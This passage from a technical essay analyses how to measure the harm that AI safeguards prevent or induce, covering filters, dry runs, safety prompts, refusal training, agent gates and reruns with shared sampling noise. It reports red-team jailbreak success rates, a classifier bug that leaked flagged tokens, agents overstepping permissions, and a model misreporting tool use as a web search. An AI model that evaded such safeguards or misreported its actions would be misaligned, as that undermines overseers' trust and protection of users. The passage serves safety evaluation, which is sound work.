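The replacement must also be harmless. A fixed message is easy to check, except in cases like the medical emergency mentioned earlier, where a stock refusal could itself do harm. Text from a guard model is riskier, since some guard models have answered harmful requests instead of classifying them (Young, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*).

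Finally, the user must not have seen any of the draft, but many chat products show answers as the model writes them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters built at Anthropic. One checks the input. The other scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the stream when the score crosses a threshold. By then the user has read the opening. During testing, an implementation error also let people receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One attack appeared to succeed completely until the team traced the result to this error.

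If the opening and the full answer are both harmful, the prompt is always harmful, even though the log shows a block. Counting it as prevented would be a mistake, but monotonicity still holds. Monotonicity fails only if the opening is harmful and the full answer would not have been. For example, an answer might describe a dangerous home remedy, and the filter might stop the stream just before the warning that the remedy can kill.

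Streaming also removes Y(0) from the log. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier to predict, from the text so far, whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer before anything harmful appears. Nobody can then tell what the rest would have contained. The operator would have to let the model finish the draft out of the user's sight to recover Y(0).

Some checks finish too late to block the answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that summarises how developers screen their traffic, notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a slow and careful checker, asynchronously to keep delays short. If the user already has the answer when the checker flags it, the flag doesn't count as a prevented harm. OpenAI's screening for biological misuse on GPT-5's thinking models is closer to the simple filter above. A fast topic classifier runs first, and then a reasoning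 model decides whether the user may see the response.

### Dry runs

In a dry run, also called a shadow deployment, the filter classifies live traffic but blocks nothing. Each row of the log holds the answer the user received, which gives Y(0), and the filter's decision, which gives Y(1) through the formula above. Users are unprotected during the dry run, as in the off condition of a coin-flip experiment, unless an older filter stays active. If one does, the dry run measures what the new filter would add to it.

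Databricks offers a "Log" mode of this kind. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026), which proposes a security layer around language-model applications, also lists an "alert" action that records a violation without blocking it.

Sharma and colleagues applied Anthropic's classifiers to 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, where they would have raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05 percent for the next version, measured through shadow deployment on production traffic. The developers treat both figures as measures of inconvenience to ordinary users. Neither figure measures how many of the flagged answers were harmful.

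The share of exchanges in which a filter prevents a harmful output can't exceed the share it flags, because a filter can't prevent harm in a draft it doesn't flag. A filter that flags 0.05 percent of exchanges prevents a harmful output in at most 5 of every 10,000.

To estimate how much harm a filter prevents, someone has to judge the drafts. Suppose a dry run covers a million exchanges and the filter flags 500. Reviewers read all 500 and find that 300 are harmful, so the filter would have prevented harm in 300 exchanges. Estimating the share of all harms it would have stopped is harder, because the harms it missed are scattered among the 999,500 unflagged exchanges. If reviewers read 20,000 of these and find two harmful ones, the estimate is about 100 missed harms, which means the filter stops 75 percent of the total (300 of about 400). Because the reviewers found only two missed harms,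 the 95 percent interval is wide, running from about 12 to 361 missed harms, and the filter could be stopping anywhere from 45 to 96 percent.

Reviewers should therefore spend most of their effort on the unflagged traffic, where a record of verdicts alone is also least useful. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), a study of filters for streamed text, describes a mode that compares the verdicts of two implementations without keeping any customer text. This protects privacy and can show that a new version behaves like the old one. However, according to the study, even perfect agreement between the two gives no estimate of how much harmful language both miss.

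A dry run can also miscount the requests that real enforcement would block. When Databricks enforces a guardrail, it blocks any request for which the guard model times out or returns something unreadable. In log mode the same request passes through silently, so the dry run undercounts blocks. In a long conversation, only the first would-be block shows what enforcement would do, because the later turns would then have followed a refusal instead of an answer. Users may also react to a rule before it takes effect. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that tests new usage controls in shadow mode while showing users how much of their allowance they have used, so they may already be cutting back.

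Two-stage filters leave another gap in dry-run logs. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a newer system that screens all traffic with a lightweight probe of the model's activations and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A dry-run log therefore has no verdict from the stronger classifier for exchanges that the probe passed. The log is enough to evaluate the system as built, but not a version with a more sensitive probe.

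Dry runs are good at finding false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a checker that looks for fabricated content in the output of a working agent system. On its first live run, it flagged a star-rating field that legitimately repeated across about ten sources, an error that would have recurred daily. The developers fixed it the same day, and the checker then flagged nothing for the 26 days of the preregistered trial. It therefore raised no false alarms during the trial, but it also prevented no fabrications. The evidence that it can catch them comes from an offline test, in which it caught six out of six.

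### Filters that rewrite what they flag

Many filters can edit or replace a response instead of blocking it. A Databricks guardrail can "sanitize" text, for instance by replacing an email address with a placeholder, and the firewall proposal includes redirecting the user to a safe response or a fallback workflow. Other systems might ask the model to try again. The new text can be harmful even when the original draft was not. For example, deleting a sentence could remove a warning, and a second attempt could be worse than the first.

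Monotonicity no longer holds by construction, but the log still puts an upper bound on how often it can fail. When the filter flags nothing, the user gets the same text as without it, so Y(1) equals Y(0). An induced prompt must therefore be one where the filter flagged a harmless draft. In the invented dry run, this happened in 200 of the million exchanges, so if the filter rewrote drafts instead of blocking them, it could induce harm in at most 0.02 percent of exchanges.

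In Mueller and Pearl's ε-limited harm, the analyst had to choose a maximum induced share without help from the log. For a filter that acts only on what it flags, the flag rate is always a valid choice. This is true even when the filter rewrites the prompt before the model sees it, as Databricks' redaction of personal data can do. In that case no draft based on the original prompt exists, but the log still records how often the filter acted.

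### Safety prompts and training

A safety prompt adds instructions to every input, so it has no flag rate, and the model may write a different answer to any prompt, including those it would have answered safely anyway. Y(0) and Y(1) then depend on two separate texts, and the second can be worse than the first. The three tasks on which Dai and Wang's agent misbehaved only with its guardrail instructions are possible examples.

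The same is true of refusal training, which changes the model's weights. Sharma and colleagues measured attack success on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, in which outsiders tried to extract dangerous information. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, then added harmlessness training, an input classifier and an output classifier. The first two columns below give the approximate attack success rates. The other two follow from the bounds for the training step and from monotonicity for the classifiers, which can only block.

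| Safeguard added | Success before | Success after | Prevented | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness training | 16% | 14% | 2–16% | 0–14% |
| Input classifier | 14% | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| Output classifier | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0% |

The training lowered the success rate by only two points, but it could have changed the outcome for anywhere up to 30 percent of the prompts, although that extreme is implausible. Together, the two classifiers lowered the success rate by another 13.5 points, and there is no such doubt about how many outcomes they changed. However, this early version refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. The two-point drop also doesn't show that harmlessness training does little in general, because the red teamers wrote these prompts to get past the guarded system, often by disguising the question. The researchers think this is why even the unprotected model had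 a success rate of only 16 percent.

For a later test, the team assembled a set of synthetic jailbreaks and removed any prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This is sensible for testing a filter, but such a set can't reveal harm that safety training induces, because it has almost no prompts that the model would answer harmlessly without that training. A test for induced harm has to include prompts of that kind.

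Safe-completion training teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of refusing outright. Its effect depends on which model counts as the "off" condition. If that model has no safety training, safe-completion training will probably prevent a lot of harm and induce little. If it is a model trained to refuse, some refusals are replaced with partial answers, which may be harmful where a refusal would not have been. A developer who switches from refusals to safe completions should therefore expect the change to induce harm on some prompts, even if the average harm rate falls.

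The design of these safeguards doesn't show whether monotonicity holds, so evidence has to come from the subgroup test described earlier, with languages or models as the subgroups. A higher harm rate with the safeguard on in any subgroup refutes monotonicity, but a lower rate doesn't prove it.

### A safety prompt in English and Japanese

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, found that one safety prompt had opposite effects in English and Japanese, which the paper calls "alignment backfire". Each simulation put ten characters, all played by the model Llama 3.3 70B, in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, a fixed script introduced sexual themes, coercion and punishment for anyone who resisted. The safety prompt told a character to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive situations and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui gave it to none, two, five, eight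 or all ten characters, and ran each version 15 times in each language, for 150 runs in total.

The outcome was an index of "collective pathology" based on keywords and punctuation. It puts three rates on a common scale, then adds the rate of utterances with marks of private thought, such as parentheses, to the rate with sexual terms and subtracts the rate with protective language. A higher index is meant to indicate more pathology. In English, the average fell from +1.27 when no character had the safety prompt to −1.22 when all ten had it. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to +1.00.

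Fukui later repeated the two extreme conditions with two other models, using 10 runs per condition. The table gives the change in the index, in standard deviations.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

An average can rise only if some runs score higher than they would have otherwise, so at face value the prompt is not monotone for this index when Llama writes in Japanese.

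There are several reasons to be cautious about the Japanese effect. Its 95 percent interval runs from +0.06 to +1.92, which barely excludes zero. Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered in the abstract, but says in the methods section that this one was exploratory and that nobody had predicted the reversal. Fukui also states that the scores were standardised within each combination of language and condition. That would make every average zero, so the calculation must have differed from the description.

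Results from the other two models don't show whether the reversal is specific to Llama. Before trusting a comparison, Fukui checked whether the safety prompt increased protective language by at least 20 percent. It met that threshold with Llama, but not with either of the other models in either language. Those models may not be prone to the reversal, or the prompt may have had little influence on them.

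The largest problem here is that the index counts characters' private thoughts, written in parentheses, which few people would call harmful in themselves. Llama's protective language increased in Japanese when the characters had the safety prompt, so the rise in the index must have come from private thoughts or sexual terms. A second study, with 1,174 runs in 16 languages, suggests it came from private thoughts. The index rose with the safety prompt in eight languages and fell in the other eight, and the two groups differed significantly in marks of private thought but not in sexual or protective content. The simulations give a good reason to check safety prompts separately in each language, but only weak evidence that a safety prompt has ever induced a harmful output.

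### Warnings given to an agent

Some guard models for agents try to predict what an action will lead to. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no predictions. In the second, it could consult a predictor about a planned action but was free to ignore the forecast. In the third, a gate checked every eligible action, blocked those with a bad forecast, asked the agent for a revised plan, and checked that plan too.

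The researchers tested four models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. For the workflows, the table shows a safety score from 0 to 100, which falls when the agent oversteps its permissions. For the household tasks, it shows the percentage of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe.

| Model | Workflows: none | Advice | Gate | Household: none | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
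| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Workflow safety scores were lower with optional advice for two of the four models. If those drops are real, some workflows went worse because the agent had access to forecasts. A possible explanation appears in one transcript, where the agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without checking further.

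The falls are small, however, at 3.4 points for Qwen and 1.9 for GLM, and scores can also move for reasons other than the advice. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor, but its rate of safe success was still 5.5 points lower in the advice condition. Either chance or the mere presence of the tool caused that drop. The two benchmarks use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it makes a two-point fall like GLM's hard to interpret. The Qwen result is somewhat firmer because advice from two other predictors also lowered Qwen's safety score.

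The gate raised the workflow score for all four models. It resembles an output filter, and the same argument applies to a single blocked action, as long as stopping the action does no damage. The argument doesn't extend to the whole task, because the agent writes a new plan after a block and everything afterwards may differ. In the household tasks, safe success rose sharply for Gemini, fell by seven points for GLM and changed little for the other two. Part of GLM's fall came from tasks it no longer completed, so not all of it was a loss of safety.

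When Zhao and colleagues also gave the gate inverted predictions for Qwen, the safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with genuine predictions, while the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score can rise through obstruction alone, just as a filter that blocked every draft would prevent all harm.

The table below gives the verdict for each type of safeguard, for the immediate output only.

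| Safeguard | Does monotonicity hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter that replaces a finished draft | Yes, by construction | The user gets the same draft or a harmless message |
| Input filter that only blocks | Yes, by construction | Other prompts reach the model unchanged, but blocked ones leave no draft |
| Output filter on a stream | Almost always | It could cut an answer off before a warning that made it safe |
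| Dry run, alert or late check | Yes, trivially | The output doesn't change, so nothing is prevented either |
| Redaction, rewriting, redirection or retry | Not guaranteed | New text can be worse, but the induced share can't exceed the flag rate |
| Safety prompt | Not guaranteed | It can change every answer; evidence of a reversal is weak and comes from an index |
| Refusal training | Not guaranteed | The trained model writes a different answer, and average rates leave wide bounds |
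| Safe-completion training | Doubtful when the alternative is refusal | A partial answer can be harmful where a refusal was not |
| Optional warnings to an agent | Doubtful | Safety scores fell for two of four models, though by little |
| Gate that makes an agent revise its plan | For the blocked action, but not for the whole task | Later actions depend on the revised plan |

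## Rerunning logged prompts under the other condition

An operator can often send a language model the same prompt again with the safeguard switched the other way, whereas a doctor can't go back and withhold a drug the patient has already taken. Reruns matter most for safety prompts and refusal training, because we can't tell from the design of these safeguards whether they are monotone. If a filter only blocks outputs, an operator who kept the blocked drafts can read those instead of rerunning the prompts.

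For example, an operator sends one logged prompt to the model 1,000 times with a safety prompt off and 1,000 times with it on, and reviewers judge whether each answer is harmful. If 400 answers in the first batch and 300 in the second are harmful, the logged prompt's harm probability is about 0.4 with the safety prompt off and 0.3 with it on.

Averaging these probabilities over all logged prompts gives p0 and p1 for the same set of prompts, which removes confounding and the overlap problem. Users don't receive the rerun answers, so an operator who would never switch off a filter for live questions about nerve agents can do so in a rerun.

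Reruns can also narrow the bounds on the prevented share. Suppose the weak filter from earlier, which lowers the harm rate from 30 to 25 percent, turns out to face four kinds of prompt:

| Share of prompts | Harm probability, off | Harm probability, on | Prevented, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 12.5% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0–5% |
| 62.5% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

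Reruns narrow the range for the prevented share from 5 to 30 percent, which the overall rates allowed, to 5 to 10 percent. All the remaining uncertainty comes from prompts that sometimes get a harmful answer and sometimes don't. If the model always gave the same answer to the same input, reruns would show which stratum each prompt belongs to.

A rerun doesn't show what a particular logged output would have been under the other condition. Suppose the prompt above got a harmful answer with the safety prompt off. A rerun with the safety prompt on will be harmless 70 percent of the time, but a rerun with it off would also be harmless 60 percent of the time. A harmless rerun is therefore very weak evidence that the safety prompt would have changed the logged answer.

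### OpenAI's reruns of ChatGPT conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI reruns old conversations to forecast how a new model will behave before release. The two conditions are an old model and a new one, so the work tests reruns as a technique but doesn't directly measure the effect of filters.

The researchers sampled user messages from conversations with the model in use at the time, kept each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and had the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about using a tool. After the new model's release, they graded its real conversations the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025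 and March 2026.

The typical forecast was close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Among harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by at least that much, the reruns predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. Across all 27 cases, the lead shrank to 20 against 16. For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay where it was under the previous model did about as well overall. (The team fixed its main GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected errors in the baselines.)

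Reruns were better at detecting large changes than small ones. The weak filter changes the harm rate by a factor of only 1.2, which is smaller than the typical error of these forecasts.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The reruns predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why such errors occurred, Williams and colleagues also reran GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any gap between those reruns and the real rates had to come from the rerun setup or from chance. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software sampled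 answers differently from the live service, a problem they have since fixed.

An operator studying a safeguard should run the same check. If the log has the filter on and the operator reruns only the "off" condition, any flaw in the rerun setup will look like an effect of the filter. Rerunning both conditions exposes the flaw and, if it affects them equally, removes it from the difference between them.

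Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, but this is less of a problem for reruns than for traditional tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation, it labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of reruns as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conversations from each traditional test.

### When reruns fail

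A rerun requires the model that wrote the logged answer. If the provider has retired it, the operator can only use a successor, so the model changes along with the safeguard. Rates of harmful output can differ widely between models. In the OpenAI data, hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4.

Outside auditors usually have neither the private log nor control of the safeguard. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute for the log. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023–2024, and had five OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in each. The resulting misbehaviour rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average for the three newest models, but the errors were about 37 times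 larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools. The reruns went through OpenAI's full set of safeguards. An auditor who uses a public interface likewise observes only the "on" condition, because the provider decides whether a filter is active.

The prompt text may also be missing. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, business customers, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Someone planning to ask for something dangerous may well prefer a temporary chat, so a safeguard could matter most on the prompts that are hardest to rerun.

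Agents raise a harder problem because their answers depend on files, websites and other tools that change after the original run. Letting an agent act on live systems with a safeguard off could also cause the damage the operator wants to measure. Williams and colleagues worked with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a second language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as real 11.6 percent of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, which is close to guessing. This shows that the simulated tools are plausible, but not that a real tool would have returned the same result,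 and one wrong file listing can change what an agent does next.

Later turns in a conversation are hard to rerun even without tools. Suppose a filter was on throughout a conversation and the operator reruns the fifth message with it off. The first four answers still come from the filtered system, so the rerun measures only the effect of switching the filter off at the fifth message, not of having it off throughout. The user's sixth message can't be reused, because it responds to an answer the rerun replaced. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. That is reassuring for a change of model, but blocking an answer disrupts a conversation far more than wording it differently does.

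Finally, reruns can miss rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Rerunning each prompt many times helps only if the log contains the prompts that lead to the harm.

### The same probabilities with different strata

Even if none of these problems arises and the operator knows that a prompt's probability of harm is exactly 0.4 in the off condition and 0.3 in the on condition, the prompt's stratum is still undetermined. It depends on how the random draws in the two conditions are paired. A rule for pairing them is called a coupling.

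With independent draws, the model answers once under each condition, using fresh random numbers each time. The chance that the answer is harmful with the safeguard off and harmless with it on is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent. The chance of the reverse is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent.

Now suppose both conditions share one random number between 0 and 1. The "off" answer is harmful if the number is below 0.4, and the "on" answer is harmful if it is below 0.3. Numbers between 0.3 and 0.4 give a prevented harm, and no number gives an induced harm. A third rule could make the "on" answer harmful when the number is above 0.7, which also happens 30 percent of the time.

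| Coupling | Prevented | Induced | Always harmful | Never harmful | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 28% | 18% | 12% | 42% | −10 points |
| Shared number | 10% | 0% | 30% | 60% | −10 points |
| Opposed number | 40% | 30% | 0% | 30% | −10 points |

The harm probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3 in every row, and a million separate runs would only confirm those values. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a given case.

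The choice between independent draws and a shared number can decide a dispute. Suppose this prompt produced a harmful output with the safeguard off, and someone asks whether the safeguard would have stopped it. The probability that it would have, Tian and Pearl's probability of necessity, is 70 percent with independent draws (28 ÷ 40) and 25 percent with a shared number (10 ÷ 40). A court that asks whether the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the harm would get a yes with independent draws and a no with a shared number.

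Rerunning each prompt once and counting the four combinations of outcomes can also make a safeguard that does nothing appear to induce harm, because the outputs are independent draws. If every prompt has a harm probability of 0.3 under both conditions, harm will appear prevented in 21 percent of prompts and induced in another 21 percent. Dai and Wang's three tasks with abnormal behaviour only under the guardrail could have arisen this way.

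### Gumbel-max sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random. Gumbel-max sampling is a way of making that pick which separates the model's probabilities from the randomness:

1. Take the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. Draw a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.
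3. Add each token's random number to its logarithm.
4. Choose the token with the highest total.

Over many draws, the frequency of each token matches its probability. To compare two conditions, the analyst keeps the random numbers from the second step and changes only the probabilities.

Suppose an answer can begin with "Sure", which always leads to harm, or "Sorry", which never does. The probability of "Sure" is 0.4 with the safeguard off and 0.3 with it on. Let the random numbers be 0.90 for "Sure" and 0.30 for "Sorry".

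| Safeguard | Total for "Sure" | Total for "Sorry" | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −0.92 + 0.90 = −0.02 | −0.51 + 0.30 = −0.21 | Sure |
| On | −1.20 + 0.90 = −0.30 | −0.36 + 0.30 = −0.06 | Sorry |

This draw is a prevented harm. The output depends only on the gap between the two random numbers. It is "Sure" if the number for "Sure" exceeds the number for "Sorry" by more than 0.405 with the safeguard off, or by more than 0.847 with it on. The gap exceeds 0.847 in 30 percent of draws and lies between the two thresholds in another 10 percent, which are the prevented harms. No gap produces "Sorry" with the safeguard off and "Sure" with it on, so the result matches the shared-number row of the table.

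Counterfactual stability rules out the reverse switch. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) explain that a rerun under new probabilities can replace the original token with another only if the other token's probability has been multiplied by a larger factor. In the example, the safeguard multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by 1.17 and that of "Sure" by 0.75, so a run that gave "Sorry" must give "Sorry" again. They add that stability can fail when the sampler considers only the most likely tokens, as many deployed systems do.

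With this model of the sampler, an analyst can estimate what a particular logged answer would have been under the other condition, which an ordinary rerun can't show. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory, and then replay the same noise under the new condition. If nobody saved the state, an analyst can follow Ravfogel and colleagues, who draw the noise at random from the values that would have produced the logged text. For example, a logged "Sure" with the safeguard off means that the gap was above 0.405. Three-quarters of such gaps are also above 0.847, so with the safeguard on, the reconstructed answer is "Sure" 75 percent of the time and "Sorry" 25 percent. This matches the earlier 25 percent and depends on the assumption that the sampler works this way.

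### Why stable tokens don't make a monotone answer

Stability applies to one word choice at a time. Once two answers differ by a word, the next word is chosen in a different context, so reusing the same random numbers can produce a harmful answer in place of a safe one.

An invented model gives two-word advice about bleach. "Always dilute" and "Never inhale" are harmless, while "Always inhale" and "Never dilute" are harmful. After "Always", the model is equally likely to choose "dilute" or "inhale". After "Never", it chooses "dilute" 20 percent of the time. The safeguard changes only the first word, lowering the chance of "Always" from 60 to 40 percent. This reduces the probability of harmful advice from 38 to 32 percent.

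With shared Gumbel noise, the first word changes from "Always" to "Never" in 20 percent of runs. Those runs divide as follows:

| Share of these runs | Safeguard off | Safeguard on | Stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always inhale | Never inhale | Prevented |
| 30% | Always dilute | Never inhale | Never harmful |
| 20% | Always dilute | Never dilute | Induced |

The safeguard prevents harm in 10 percent of runs and causes it in 4 percent, so it lowers the average rate of harm by 6 percentage points. Monotonicity, which would require that the safeguard never cause harm, fails even though every token choice satisfies counterfactual stability.

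In experiments with real models, answers diverge quickly. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 continue the first five words of Wikipedia sentences, then regenerated each text with the same noise using the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. One text about an Egyptian weightlifter became a text about an Egyptian squash player. The researchers explain that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly because each token depends on the ones before it. In another test, they edited a single fact in GPT2-XL, an older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. With the noise held fixed, 45.4 percent of the regenerated texts still placed it in Paris, and many texts changed in ways unrelated to the museum's location. The researchers suggest that these changes are either side effects of the edit or due to spurious associations in the model between places and other content.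 Refusal training also changes a model's weights, so there is no reason to expect its effects to be limited to the harmful part of an answer.

### Saving runs with shared noise

Shared noise can make comparisons between models more precise, whether or not the strata are meaningful. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, ran pairs of models with the same random numbers. This doesn't change either model's distribution of answers, so the expected difference between the models stays the same. But if the two models tend to succeed or fail together under the same noise, the measured difference varies less from run to run.

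For one prompt, the variance of the difference is the prevented share plus the induced share, minus the square of the average effect. With harm probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the variance is 0.28 + 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.45 if the two runs use independent random draws, and 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 if they share a random number. With a shared number, an operator would need only a fifth as many pairs of runs for the same precision.

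The savings in the experiments were smaller but still large. The researchers compared Llama models with about one billion and three billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in computer science, running each question with ten sets of random numbers. Shared noise gave the same precision with 40 percent fewer samples. The saving reached 75 percent for models that were more alike and vanished for very different ones because their scores were almost uncorrelated. Results were similar on mathematics and coding problems, which suggests shared noise can keep outcomes aligned even in longer answers.

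These comparisons were between different models, but the method should also work for comparing one model with and without a safety prompt, because both conditions use the same vocabulary, which the method requires. The reduction in runs should be largest when the safety prompt changes the token probabilities only slightly, which is also when an operator needs the most runs to detect the prompt's effect.

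Sharing noise between runs can change any measure that depends on how answers are paired. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had a language model judge which of two answers to a question was better, and ranked six models by how often each one won. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with independent draws, but the original alone came first with shared noise. They argue that the usual rankings may partly reflect luck in the draws. One could reply that users get independent draws in practice, so a ranking based on those draws describes their experience better. More runs can't settle which ranking to use, since the two differ even with unlimited data.

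### Two versions of monotonicity

Monotonicity, as defined so far, compares two outcomes of the same unit. A weaker version compares only probabilities. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) distinguish these versions in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They study a system that helps an expert label images by giving a shortlist of labels from which the expert must choose. The system causes harm when the expert would have been right without the shortlist but is wrong with it.

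Counterfactual monotonicity is the assumption that an expert who would label an image correctly from a long list would also, with everything else held fixed, label it correctly from a shorter list that still contains the right label. Interventional monotonicity is the weaker assumption that the probability of a correct choice is at least as high with the shorter list. An experiment can test the weaker assumption by giving different people different lists, but it can't test the counterfactual one because the same person can't see the same image for the first time with both lists.

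Under counterfactual monotonicity, the stronger assumption, the system can cause harm only by leaving out the right label. The harm rate is then exactly the share of cases in which the expert was right when working alone and the shortlist lacked the right label. Under interventional monotonicity, the weaker assumption, that share is only the minimum. The maximum adds every case in which the expert was wrong when working alone and the shortlist contained the right label. If the first share is 2 percent and the second is 15 percent, the harm rate is 2 percent under the stronger assumption and between 2 and 17 percent under the weaker one. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the minimum and maximum was often large in their data.

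The distinction also applies to safeguards, although the study didn't consider them. Interventional monotonicity would mean that the safeguard doesn't raise any prompt's probability of harm. The prompt with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 satisfies this under every coupling, but its induced share could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent. It satisfies counterfactual monotonicity only with the shared number.

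Reruns can test the interventional version prompt by prompt. A prompt fails the test if the safeguard raises its harm probability. If the rise is from 0.1 to 0.3, the safeguard induces harm in at least 20 percent of the prompt's runs, whatever the coupling. Some measured rises may be due to chance. If the safeguard had no effect on any of 10,000 prompts, about 250 would still show a rise of more than 1.96 standard errors. The operator can rerun the prompts that show such a rise, using fresh draws, to see which rises persist.

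### Are the strata real when outputs are random?

The argument for treating strata as real is that computers generate random numbers by a fixed procedure, so the prompt, the model and the state of the random number generator together determine the output. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe two runs with the same random numbers as two possible worlds in which everything is equal except the model. On this view, Y(0) and Y(1) both exist for each logged run, and an operator who saved the generator's state can compute the missing one. The researchers also point out that PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses a Gumbel-max sampler by default, so the coupling can reflect how a system actually works.

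The main objection is that the strata can change even when the safeguard doesn't. A sampler might place "Sure" and "Sorry" side by side on a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick the one where a random number lands. If a programmer puts "Sure" first in both conditions, the safeguard prevents harm in 10 percent of runs and induces it in none. If the programmer reverses the order when the safeguard is on, it prevents harm in 40 percent of runs and induces it in 30 percent. No user could notice the change, and the probability of harm in each condition stays the same. It seems odd to say that the safeguard induces harm in 30 percent of runs with one ordering and in none with the other.

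Reversing the order is contrived, and defenders of Gumbel-max can say that a sensible coupling should keep the original choice unless the change in probabilities justifies a different one. But this is an argument about which convention to prefer. Ravfogel and colleagues justify theirs partly by precedent, citing a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in which people add random noise to the value of each option and choose the highest. Corvelo Benz and colleagues accept that stability may not always be appropriate and must be justified by knowledge of the particular field. Appealing to a real random number generator also has limits, because a live service handles many requests at once, and switching on a safeguard may change a request's timing or length and so the random numbers it receives. A rerun with the same noise and the safeguard on may therefore describe something that would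 never have happened.

The objection is weak for a filter that reads a finished draft. The same draft exists under both conditions, so the system supplies the coupling, and a prevented harm is a particular harmful text that the user didn't receive. With safety prompts and refusal training, the two conditions don't share a draft, so the strata of individual runs are best treated as a modelling choice. Anyone who reports a prevented share should state the coupling or give the whole range of possible values.

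An operator can avoid choosing a coupling by reporting effects on prompts instead of on individual runs. For example, reruns might show that a safety prompt lowers the probability of harm by more than 10 percentage points on 8 percent of prompts and raises it by more than 10 points on 1 percent. These figures don't depend on a coupling, and anyone with the model and the prompts can check them.

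## Latent groups in the pretrial risk-assessment experiment

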